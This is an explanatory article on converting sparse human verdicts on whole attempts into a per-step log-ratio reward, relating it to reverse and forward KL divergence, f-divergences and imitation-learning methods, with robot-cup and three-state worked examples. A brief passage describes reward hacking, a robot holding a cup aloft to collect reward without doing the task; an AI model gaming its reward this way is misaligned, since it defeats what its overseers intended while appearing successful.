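# Turning sparse human evaluations into a per-step reward with the KL divergence between expert and policy state distributions

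## What problem does this reward try to solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. This works best when someone can write the reward as a formula. For many tasks nobody can, but a person who watches a finished attempt can often tell at once whether it went well.

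The log-ratio reward turns people's judgements of whole attempts into a number for every step. It compares how often each situation comes up in the attempts people approved with how often it comes up in the system's current behaviour. The system earns reward in situations that are more common among the approved attempts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, links these per-step rewards to the single goal of making the two distributions of situations match.

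### Why one verdict per attempt teaches slowly

A robot arm learning to put a cup on a shelf might make 100 attempts of 200 small movements each, while a person watches them all and approves 20. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) trained a real robot arm on similar tasks, such as putting an object in a pot, with a person marking each success.

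The robot has now made 20,000 movements and received 100 yes-or-no answers. Suppose that in attempt 37 the gripper closed around the cup and the arm lifted it to the right height, but the cup then clipped the edge of the shelf and fell. The person rejects the attempt. A simple learning rule makes every movement in a rejected attempt a little less likely, so it discourages the good grasp as well as the bad approach to the shelf. Working out which actions caused the outcome is called the credit assignment problem. In *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies*, Gangwani, Liu and Peng (2018) attribute the poor results of standard algorithms to this problem when a reward arrives only at the end of an attempt.

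The mistakes average out over enough attempts, because a good grasp turns up more often in approved attempts than in rejected ones and so receives more credit than blame. But this may require a very large number of attempts, and each one here takes time on a physical machine and a person's attention.

Asking the person to score every movement would require 20,000 judgements for the cup instead of 100, and most would be hard to make. Whether it helps to turn the wrist two degrees to the left at step 40 depends on what the arm does at step 60. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) tried something similar with two Atari games. A person went through recorded play and marked individual actions and states as good or bad, and could also answer "cannot tell" or skip the rest of a recording. Because a person can supply only a limited number of marks, Xiao and colleagues had to train a neural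 network to extend them to unmarked states.

Technion's *RL with trajectory feedback* points out that judging a whole sequence can be easier than judging each action in it. The project reports that 200 labelled short sequences were enough to learn a reward that made a previously unsolvable task solvable. But even judgments of whole sequences are too expensive to collect from people in many studies, so the experiments in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) use labels that a program computes from a hidden reward function. The paper describes this as the standard approach. Much of the evidence in this field therefore comes from simulated judges, whose labels aren't affected by fatigue or changes of mind.

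### States, policies and where the time goes

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) gives the common form. At each time step $t$, the system observes a state $s_t$, which for the robot might consist of its joint angles, the opening of its gripper and the position of the cup. The system chooses an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the system receives a reward $r_t$. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

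A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. In current work it is usually a neural network. A trajectory is one complete attempt, the sequence of states and actions from start to end. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A reward is sparse if it arrives rarely, as the person's evaluation does, and dense if it arrives at every step.

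The state distribution of a policy is the share of its discounted time that it spends in each state. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, write it as

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The sum adds the chances of being in state $s$ at each step, with later steps discounted, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares of all the states add up to 1. For example, if $\gamma = 0.5$ and a robot spends its first step at the table, its second lifting and all later steps at the shelf, the three shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

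This distribution matters because it determines a policy's expected return. If the reward depends on the state alone, the expected return equals $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r(s)$, which depends on the policy only through $d_\pi$. Gangwani and colleagues conclude that searching for a good policy amounts to searching for a good distribution. They, like much of the literature, use a distribution over state-action pairs instead of states, but the same reasoning applies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses the other common name, occupancy measure, adds that comparing these distributions is better than comparing actions because it also captures the states that the actions lead to. For example, two policies may move the wrist in almost the same way, yet one leaves the cup on the shelf and the other leaves it on the floor.

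### The distance between two distributions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the KL divergence as

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. Individual terms can be negative, but the total cannot. Since $\log u$ is at most $u - 1$, the negative of the divergence, which is the sum of $P(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$, is at most the sum of $Q(x) - P(x)$, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

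The cup gives an example with two outcomes. Suppose that in the approved attempts the cup is at the shelf for half of the time, and that in the rejected attempts it never gets there. (Discounting is left aside here to keep the numbers simple.) Approved attempts make up a fifth of the total, so over all 100 attempts the cup is at the shelf for 10% of the time. Call the distribution of the approved attempts $d_E$, with E for "expert". It gives 0.5 to "at the shelf" and 0.5 to "elsewhere", while the policy's own distribution $d_\pi$ gives 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms,

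$$D(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E) = 0.1 \log\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9 \log\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

$$D(d_E \,\|\, d_\pi) = 0.5 \log\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \log\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51$$

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Researchers who want a symmetric measure sometimes add the values for both orders, as in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). The log-ratio reward corresponds to the reverse KL, which averages over the states the policy visits, whereas the forward KL averages over the expert's states.

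### The method in four steps

1. The policy makes a batch of attempts, and people give a verdict on each one.
2. The approved attempts go into a store, the approved set. The states in it serve as samples from the expert distribution $d_E$. For the cup, 20 approvals supply 4,000 states.
3. A comparison of these states with the states that the policy now visits gives an estimate of the density ratio $d_E(s)/d_\pi(s)$, which is how many times more common a state is under the expert than under the policy.
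4. Each step of each attempt receives the reward $\log d_E(s) - \log d_\pi(s)$, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on it.

The cycle then repeats with new attempts. We can show what the fourth step does for the robot by splitting "elsewhere" into two situations, carrying the cup and having an empty gripper. In this example, the approved attempts spend 40% of their time in the first situation and 10% in the second, and the rejected attempts spend 15% and 85%.

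| Situation | Share in approved attempts | Share in all attempts | Ratio | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup at the shelf | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | +1.61 |
| Carrying the cup | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | +0.69 |
| Gripper empty | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1/7 | −1.95 |

Attempt 37, which the person rejected, now earns 0.69 for every step in which the arm carried the cup, because carrying is twice as common in the attempts that people liked. Nobody told the robot that carrying is useful. Situations that all attempts share, such as the starting position, have a ratio close to 1 and earn roughly nothing.

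The rewards go out of date as the policy learns. When the robot starts carrying the cup more often, the ratio for carrying falls and needs a new estimate. A short derivation shows why these per-step rewards push the policy towards matching the approved attempts. If it ever matched them exactly, every ratio would be 1 and every reward zero. The table also suggests that a robot that simply held the cup in the air would collect reward for a while without doing what anyone wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

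The method also needs at least one success to start from. Gangwani and colleagues describe the same problem for their own, related algorithm, using a robot in a maze that earns a reward only in one far corner. Until the robot happens to reach that corner, every stored attempt has a total reward of zero, so imitating them is useless. Similarly, if a person has to reject all of the first 100 attempts at the shelf, $d_E$ is undefined. Graded ratings would help here because they can separate better failures from worse ones.

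### The usual alternative

The more common way to learn from human judgement is to fit a reward model. Paul Christiano and colleagues did much to establish this approach in 2017 with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. People compare two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network learns to give each step a reward so that the clip with the higher total is probably the one the person picked, and a standard algorithm then trains the policy on those rewards. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) builds on a variant in which people rate single clips on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". For language models, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zhang calls it widely adopted, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) still treats training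 reward models as a core part of it. In RLHF, the reward model typically scores only the finished text, so the credit assignment problem returns because the score doesn't show which words made an answer good.

Wang and colleagues object that a separate reward model reduces everything people have expressed to one number per step and may lose information, such as which states the preferred attempts visited. The log-ratio reward is also one number per step, although it starts from the approved states themselves. In any large state space, estimating the ratio also requires a trained network, so the method should not be considered simpler on the grounds that it avoids training a reward model.

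### Where the method comes from

No paper appears to have introduced the whole method under a name of its own, but it combines several older lines of work. State marginal matching looks for a policy whose state distribution is close to a chosen target. In imitation learning, a system copies an expert's demonstrations, and *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) treats this as minimising a divergence between the policy's and the expert's visitation distributions. Self-imitation replaces the expert's demonstrations with the system's own best attempts. Gangwani and colleagues derived a per-step reward from that idea in 2018 using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, and *Match or Replay* (2026) continues this work. None of these methods needs a human judge, because a programmed reward can pick out the best attempts.

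Other researchers have combined human evaluations with a distance between distributions in different ways. Wang and colleagues pull the policy towards the trajectories that an annotator prefers, but they measure the distance with a kernel function, a formula for how similar two states are, instead of KL divergence. Wu and colleagues use KL divergence, but to push the policy away from low-rated behaviour. *DiVeR* (2026) estimates how much more often successful attempts visit a state and action than failed ones do, and uses the result to rank a robot's candidate actions.

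The closest method to this one is by Tsao and colleagues, who turn success labels into a log-ratio reward for every step and show its connection to KL divergence. However, their ratio compares successes with failures, while the method described here compares successes with everything the policy does. For the carried cup the difference is small. Their ratio is 0.40 to 0.15, and the one used here is 0.40 to 0.20. The rejected attempts never reached the shelf, so the ratio of successes to failures there is infinite, and Tsao and colleagues have to cap the reward at a fixed value. Measured against all 100 attempts, the ratio at the shelf is 5.

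## How does a distance between two distributions become a reward at every step?

The reverse KL divergence between a policy and the approved attempts is an average over states, and the term for each state supplies the reward at that step. The average itself is one number for a whole batch of behaviour, so using it as the reward would give the policy nothing to learn from. If the divergence were 0.498, for example, every step in the batch would receive −0.498, whether it was good or bad.

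Written with a minus sign, so that higher is better, the reverse KL is

$$-D(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\big[\log d_E(s) - \log d_\pi(s)\big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the log-ratio reward, $r(s)$. The reward leaves out the factor $d_\pi(s)$ because the policy already visits each state with that frequency. If a policy receives $r(s)$ at every step, its average reward is therefore minus the reverse KL, and its expected return is that average divided by $1-\gamma$.

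In a small example, the policy can divide its time among three states, A, B and C, in any proportion.

| State | Expert's share | Policy's share | Reward per step | Share × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.10 | −0.659 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | +1.61 | +0.161 |

The last column adds up to −0.498, which is minus the reverse KL. A step in A gets a reward of −1.10 because the policy spends three times as much of its time there as the expert does. A step in C gets +1.61 because the expert is there five times as often as the policy.

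The reward needs both of its terms. The expert term, $\log d_E$, is −1.61 in A, −1.20 in B and −0.69 in C. A policy trained on this term alone would go to C and stay there, since C is the expert's most common state. The other term, $-\log d_\pi$, is 0.51 in A, 1.20 in B and 2.30 in C, so it is largest where the policy rarely goes. Its average under the policy is the entropy of the policy's state distribution, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its time across states. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) argues that many earlier exploration methods almost match a target distribution but leave out this entropy term.

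Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), an imitation method from 2018, trained policies on a log-ratio of this kind, over state-action pairs, before the reward was explained this way. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, showed that a policy trained on this reward minimises the reverse KL, and built a general method called f-MAX on that finding. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, dispute this reading of the original AIRL, whose network has a special structure and also takes the next state as input. Their objection does not affect the algebra above.

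### Why a fixed reward gives the right gradient

The log-ratio reward contains $d_\pi$, so it changes whenever the policy changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed reward, but for a small enough update, they can treat $r(s)$ as fixed without loss of accuracy.

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of its neural network, and let $\nabla$ be the gradient with respect to them. By the product rule,

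$$\nabla \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r(s) = \sum_s r(s)\,\nabla d_\pi(s) + \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\nabla r(s)$$

An algorithm that treats the reward as fixed computes only $\sum_s r(s)\,\nabla d_\pi(s)$. To see what it misses, note that $\log d_E(s)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla r(s) = -\nabla d_\pi(s)/d_\pi(s)$. The factor $d_\pi(s)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\nabla r(s) = -\sum_s \nabla d_\pi(s) = -\nabla \sum_s d_\pi(s) = -\nabla 1 = 0$$

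The shares of all the states add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero. The fixed reward therefore gives the exact gradient of the negative reverse KL at the current policy.

In the example, if the policy moves 1% of its time from A to C, the average of the fixed reward rises by 0.01 × (1.61 + 1.10), or 0.0271. The reverse KL falls by nearly the same amount, from 0.4982 to 0.4717, a drop of 0.0265. The difference of 0.0006 between the two changes shrinks with the square of the step size, so a step one tenth as large leaves about one hundredth of the difference.

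A policy cannot change its state distribution directly. It can only change its actions, and the standard policy gradient formula connects the two:

$$\nabla\big[-D(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E)\big] = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{k>t} \gamma^k\, r(s_k)\Big]$$

Training makes each action more or less likely depending on the rewards that follow it. In attempt 37, the robot picked up the cup, carried it and then dropped it. The rewards for the carrying steps came after the grasp, so the grasp gets more credit than the actions in an attempt where the gripper stayed empty, even though the person rejected both attempts.

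Agarwal, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *f-Policy Gradients*, proved a gradient of this form for a family of divergences that includes both directions of KL. (Their "forward KL" is the reverse KL here, and vice versa.) *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) gives a derivation of a few lines for generative models in general, and uses the same zero sum to subtract a constant from the signal without changing the gradient.

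Whether it is safe to add or subtract a constant from the reward depends on how attempts end. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that a constant is harmless if all attempts have the same length, or if each step has the same chance of being the last. If the policy can end an attempt early, each extra step adds the constant again, so the constant affects whether it's worth going on. The log-ratio reward is prone to this problem because its average is minus a KL divergence and so is never positive. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) found in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this reward did poorly on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games without a fixed length. They suspect that the mostly negative rewards taught the agents to finish early. On simulated robots, where every attempt lasted 1,000 steps, the same reward did slightly better than a common alternative.

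### What happens if the reward stays frozen

The gradient is exact only at the policy that produced the reward. Suppose someone computes the three rewards once and freezes them. C has the highest reward, so the policy that maximises them spends all its time there.

| Time in A, B and C | Average frozen reward | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (the start) | −0.498 | 0.498 |
| 0.30, 0.15, 0.55 (halfway to C) | +0.556 | 0.070 |
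| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 (the expert) | +0.585 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 (always in C) | +1.609 | 0.693 |

On the way to C, the reverse KL falls to 0.070 but then climbs to 0.693, which is worse than at the start. Meanwhile the average frozen reward keeps rising, so someone who watched only the reward would think training was going well. This average is also far higher for a policy that never leaves C than for the expert.

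A short calculation explains the failure. For any new distribution $d'$, the average of the reward frozen at the old policy is

$$\sum_s d'(s) \log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)} = D(d' \,\|\, d_\pi) - D(d' \,\|\, d_E)$$

The term $-D(d' \,\|\, d_E)$ is the goal. The term $D(d' \,\|\, d_\pi)$ is a bonus for differing from the old policy, whether or not the difference is an improvement. For the policy that stays in C, this bonus is 2.303, which outweighs the loss of 0.693. The bonus is negligible near the old policy, which is why small steps are safe.

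Subtracting a penalty of $D(d' \,\|\, d_\pi)$ cancels the bonus, so the best response to the frozen reward is then the expert's distribution. In practice, researchers limit each update more crudely. Agarwal and colleagues use the clipping rule from the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much at once. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé, 2026) also uses this rule, holding the ratio fixed during each round of updates and estimating it again in the next. But small changes in actions can add up to a large change in the states a policy reaches, so clipping only approximates the penalty.

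Recomputing the reward has a large effect. At the halfway point in the table, the new rewards are −0.41 in A, +0.69 in B and −0.10 in C. B now has the highest reward, up from zero at the start, and the reward in C, which was originally the highest, is now slightly negative.

Another option is to average over policies. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, as Ni and colleagues describe it, minimises the reverse KL by fictitious play, a game-theory technique in which each new policy responds to the average of the earlier ones. In the three-state example, choosing at random before each attempt between the starting policy and the one that stays in C gives shares of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55. This mixture has a reverse KL of 0.070, although each policy is a poor match on its own.

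No fixed reward would solve the problem in the example. The average reward is a weighted sum of three numbers, and a policy that can choose the weights will put all the weight on the largest. The expert's mixture of A, B and C is optimal only if all three rewards are equal, in which case every other policy is optimal too. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this, showing that fixed reward functions cannot express goals that are convex functions of the state distribution. Matching an expert is such a goal, since *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) lists the KL divergence from an expert's occupancy measure among its convex examples.

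Agarwal and colleagues ran a related test in three simulated mazes, where a policy had to steer a point to a goal that changed between attempts. Following the gradient of the reverse KL worked in all three mazes and beat several learned rewards in the two harder ones. A standard PPO implementation performed poorly when given the same signal as an extra reward. They had expected this, because the signal changes with the policy, while ordinary algorithms are designed for a reward that doesn't. PPO, for example, trains a second network to predict future rewards, and those predictions become outdated as the signal changes. However, PPO also received the task's own reward, and each result rests on three training runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate outdated predictions as the cause.

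Because the reward changes with the policy, it contains no information about the task once the policy matches the expert and every reward is zero. Ni and colleagues note that rewards of this type are useless for training a new policy from scratch, so researchers discard them after training.

### A reward that can be kept

Ni and colleagues designed f-IRL to produce a reward that stays fixed. This doesn't contradict the result by Zahavy and colleagues, because f-IRL uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for choosing actions randomly. With this bonus, the best policy no longer always chooses the most rewarding option.

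In the simplest task, each attempt is a single choice between states A, B and C. If the entropy bonus has a weight of 1, the best policy chooses each state with a probability proportional to $e^{r(s)}$. A fixed reward of $\log d_E(s)$ then gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same as the expert's. The policy's own density no longer appears in the reward because the entropy bonus replaces that term.

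In longer tasks, random actions don't produce evenly spread states. For instance, a robot that moves at random may never get round a wall. There is no simple formula for the right reward, so f-IRL finds the reward by search. It trains a policy on the current reward, compares the states this policy visits with the expert's, and changes the reward network to favour attempts that reach states the expert visits often relative to the policy. Ni and colleagues derived the exact gradient for this change. The drawback is that each change to the reward requires more policy training, so one training loop runs inside another.

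The researchers tested f-IRL on four simulated walking and running robots. Given a single expert trajectory, it learned much faster than the reverse-KL version of f-MAX on most of the robots. The reward it learns can also train new policies, including for robots with altered physics. The comparison is less clean because the researchers mixed expert trajectories into f-IRL's gradient, which biases it until the two distributions match. They did this because the exact gradient gave little guidance while the policy was far from the expert. They also found f-MAX extremely sensitive to its settings, so its slow learning may partly reflect how hard it is to tune.

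### The forward KL and other divergences

The same derivation works for a broad family of distances. Write $u$ for the density ratio $d_E(s)/d_\pi(s)$. An f-divergence is an average of the form

$$D_f(d_E \,\|\, d_\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, f(u(s))$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(u) = -\log u$ gives the reverse KL, and $f(u) = u\log u$ gives the forward KL.

If the policy's share of a state rises by a small amount $\delta$, the weight in front of $f$ goes up and the ratio inside it goes down. Together these change the state's term by $\delta\,[f(u) - u f'(u)]$. Since the aim is to make the divergence smaller, the reward is the negative of the bracket:

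$$r_f(u) = u f'(u) - f(u)$$

For the reverse KL, this gives $\log u - 1$, which is the log-ratio reward minus a constant. For the forward KL, it gives the density ratio $u$. Ni et al. and Bourdrez et al. both derive this expression with the opposite sign. The table applies it to the three states and omits constants.

| Divergence | Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\log u$ | −1.10 | 0 | 1.61 |
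| Forward KL | $u$ | 0.33 | 1 | 5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log(1+u)$ | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.79 |

All three rank the states in the same order. Every f-divergence does, because the slope of $r_f$ is $u f''(u)$, and a convex function never has a negative second derivative. The choice of divergence affects only how far apart the rewards are.

With the forward KL, however, the average of $u$ under the policy is $\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)} = \sum_s d_E(s) = 1$. In the example, 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 is 1 up to rounding, and the average would be 1 for any other policy that visits all three states. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that this reward contains no signal and that f-MAX cannot handle the forward KL.

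That conclusion is too strong. The average is always 1 if the reward is recomputed for every policy being compared. If the reward is held fixed for one small update, as in the derivation above, it gives the exact gradient of the forward KL. Shifting 1% of the policy's time from A to C raises the average of the fixed reward by 0.047 and lowers the forward KL from 0.585 to 0.541. Agarwal and colleagues warn of this difference between following the gradient and maximising the average reward. The difference is easy to overlook with the log-ratio reward, because the two agree there.

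To get round the apparent problem, Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed the reward $-u\log u$, in a method they call FAIRL. Its average under the policy is minus the forward KL, as desired. But in the example it is +0.37 in A, 0 in B and −8.05 in C. If the reward is held fixed during an update, it pushes the policy out of C, which the policy should visit more. The term that vanished for the log-ratio reward doesn't vanish here, and an algorithm that ignores it can move the policy in the wrong direction. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed the reward's odd shape and interpreted it as covering the expert's distribution from the outside inwards.

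Experimental results for FAIRL conflict. Ghasemipour and colleagues got very good results when they tuned it separately for each robot and each amount of data, though they acknowledge that good settings were harder to find than for the log-ratio reward. Chirra and colleagues used the same settings for every reward they compared, and FAIRL performed poorly on both robots and games. They attribute this to its steep, unbounded penalties. The derivation is another reason to distrust FAIRL, but it doesn't explain why FAIRL worked so well after tuning.

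Chirra and colleagues also searched for a better formula by experiment. A language model proposed 200 candidate functions, and the researchers judged each by how closely a policy trained on it came to imitate an expert at a simplified Space Invaders. The winner was

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,\big[\tanh(x) + 1\big], \qquad x = \log u$$

which gives 0.03 in A, 0.25 in B and 0.80 in C. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it is almost flat where the policy's behaviour is close to random. On two other games it clearly beat the rewards derived from divergences. On the simulated robots it had a better average score than the log-ratio reward but a slightly lower median.

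Chirra and colleagues say that this function corresponds to no valid f-divergence and so lacks theoretical guarantees, but under the formula for $r_f$ it appears to correspond to one. The discovered reward increases smoothly with $u$, so setting $f''(u) = r'(u)/u$ gives a matching convex $f$. If the reward is held fixed for a small update, the update therefore follows the gradient of that f-divergence, although this doesn't guarantee that training as a whole will converge.

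### What each direction penalises

Minimizing the KL divergence in either direction gives the same result if the policy can match the expert exactly, but different results if it can't, for example because its network is too simple.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an expert who steers around a tree, going left half of the time and right the other half. The learner can only produce one bell-shaped spread of steering angles, so it must either pick one side or use a wide spread that covers both sides and the tree between them.

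- With the reverse KL, which counts only the places the learner goes, a learner that always goes left has shares of 1 and 0 against the expert's 0.5 and 0.5, and the divergence is only $\log 2$, or 0.69. If it ever hits the tree, where the expert never goes, the divergence is infinite.
- With the forward KL, a learner that always goes left has an infinite divergence because it misses everything the expert does on the right. If it covers both sides, the divergence is finite, however often it hits the tree.

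Researchers call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mode-covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Their rewards differ in the same way. The reverse KL's log-ratio reward goes to minus infinity as a state becomes rarer under the expert. The forward-KL reward is never negative, and it grows without limit as a state the expert visits becomes rarer under the policy.

The reverse KL suits learning from human approval because it tends to make a robot learn one approved behavior rather than blend several. If people approve of two ways of putting the cup on the shelf, a robot that blends them may hit something. A robot that learns one of them has done the job, though it may never learn the other.

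Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the two directions of KL, using a log-ratio reward for one and FAIRL for the other, on four simulated robots. They also tested behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. With four expert trajectories, the four-legged "Ant" robot scored 82 with behavioural cloning, 6,024 with the log-ratio reward and 6,607 with FAIRL. The gap between cloning and the other two methods was large on all four robots. The gap between the two directions of KL was small, and either could score higher with enough tuning.

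They concluded that the gain comes from matching the expert's states, not from the direction of the divergence. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because behavioural cloning also gets no practice in the environment. Their experts had only one way of walking, so the experiment couldn't show what the reverse KL does when there are several good solutions.

Bourdrez and colleagues have since compared the two directions of the KL on image generation, a task with a lot of variety. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in small steps, and their policy chooses settings for each step so that the partly finished images match real images with noise added. They measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that look real, and recall, roughly the share of real variety that the generated images cover. On one set of small photographs, a policy that adjusted how strongly the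 model followed the requested category reached a precision of 81.2% and a recall of 70.6% with the reverse KL, against 79.8% and 71.9% with the forward KL. Most of their other comparisons show the same pattern, usually with differences of about a percentage point or less. The direction of the KL had the effect that theory predicts, but it was far smaller than the tree example would suggest.

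## How do a few human verdicts define an expert distribution?

The simplest rule, and the one used so far, sets $d_E$ to the state distribution of the approved set. This counts every moment of an approved attempt as expert behaviour, including the clumsy ones. It also makes the log-ratio reward easy to interpret, because the reward for a state becomes the logarithm of the factor by which that state raises the chance of approval.

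### The chance of approval

Suppose people have judged a batch of attempts by the current policy, and someone picks one step at random from the whole batch. (With discounting, later steps have a smaller chance of selection.) The chance that this step is in state $s$ and also belongs to an approved attempt can take two forms:

$$P(\text{approved})\, d_E(s) = d_\pi(s)\, P(\text{approved} \mid s)$$

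Dividing both sides by $P(\text{approved})\, d_\pi(s)$ gives a version of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)} = \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid s)}{P(\text{approved})}$$

In the cup example, the 20 approved attempts out of 100 contain 4,000 of the 20,000 steps. The table shows three states that each make up 10% of all steps.

| Steps in the state | Of these, in approved attempts | Chance of approval | Ratio | Reward |
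|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 3 | +1.10 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

The first state makes up 30% of the approved steps, three times its share of all steps. Evaluators are no more likely to approve an attempt that passes through the second state than any other attempt, so that state gets no reward.

A state's chance of approval cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/P(\text{approved})$. In this batch that limit is 5, which makes the highest possible reward 1.61, the same as the earlier reward for the cup at the shelf. The highest possible reward falls as the policy improves, to 0.69 when people approve half of the attempts and 0.11 when they approve 90%. Negative rewards have no such limit, so in later training the reward mostly penalises states that lead to rejection.

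*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves the same identity using the expected number of visits to a state instead of the share of time spent there. The two versions agree if all attempts have the same length. If the approved attempts were half as long as the average, they would be 20% of the attempts but 10% of the steps, and using shares would add log 2, or 0.69, to the reward for every step. Like any constant added to the reward, this matters when the policy can end an attempt early.

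If the verdict depends only on how an attempt ends, $P(\text{approved} \mid s)$ is the state's value in the reinforcement learning sense, the return the policy can expect from there. Many algorithms already estimate values to guide training. The log-ratio reward instead gives the policy the logarithm of the value relative to the average at every step it spends in the state.

### Where the extra detail comes from

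A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. With an approval rate of 20%, the average is 0.72 bits, so the 100 verdicts carry at most 72 bits in total to cover 20,000 steps. Turning them into a dense reward adds no information about the person's judgments.

The detail comes from comparing attempts, since some states turn up more often in the approved ones. If each state took up the same share of time in every attempt, every ratio would be 1 and the verdicts would be useless.

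Such a comparison finds associations, which need not be causes. If the successful attempts happened to begin with a swing of the arm to the left, the swing earns a reward. Such coincidences are common in small samples. If five of the 100 attempts visited a state that has no effect on success, there is about a 5% chance that three or more of the five are among the 20 approved. The state would then have a ratio of at least 3 if the five spent equal time there. A robot passes through many states, so some will earn large rewards by luck. For an irrelevant state that 25 attempts visited, the chance of a ratio that high is below one in 10,000. More attempts therefore help, even without more detailed feedback.

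### States that no approved attempt visited

A reward of minus infinity makes sense for a state that rules out success. But a state may also be missing from the approved set because few attempts reached it. With only 20 approvals this will happen often, and an infinite penalty would stop the policy from exploring anything new.

A standard remedy is to pretend that each state has had a few extra visits with the average approval rate. If $n$ attempts visited the state, $k$ of them won approval, $p$ is the overall approval rate and $m$ is the number of imaginary attempts, the estimate is

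$$\hat P(\text{approved} \mid s) = \frac{k + m p}{n + m}$$

With $m = 5$ and $p = 0.2$, a state that appeared in a single rejected attempt gets a reward of −0.18. A state that appeared in 60 attempts, all rejected, gets −2.57. The formula counts attempts rather than steps because 50 steps in one rejected attempt share a single verdict and are not 50 separate pieces of evidence. It is an approximation because it ignores how long each attempt stayed in the state.

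Setting a floor on the reward is simpler. For example, mixing 1% of the policy's own distribution into $d_E$ keeps every reward at or above log 0.01, or about −4.6. However, a floor gives the same penalty to a state that failed once and one that failed 60 times. Xiao and colleagues, whose human operators marked individual actions and states, were more cautious. They trained a network with several output branches and added a reward only where the branches largely agreed, so an unfamiliar state usually earned no extra reward.

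Counting works only if states repeat. A robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so in practice a neural network has to smooth the counts by treating similar states alike.

### Fresh approvals and old ones

The identity assumes that the judged attempts came from the current policy, so $d_E$ changes as the policy does, and the policy is always trained toward the better part of its own behaviour. Russo illustrates the effect with an example for a related method. A policy chooses between two levers, which succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505, and at first it pulls each half of the time. The second lever then accounts for 50.5% of the successes.

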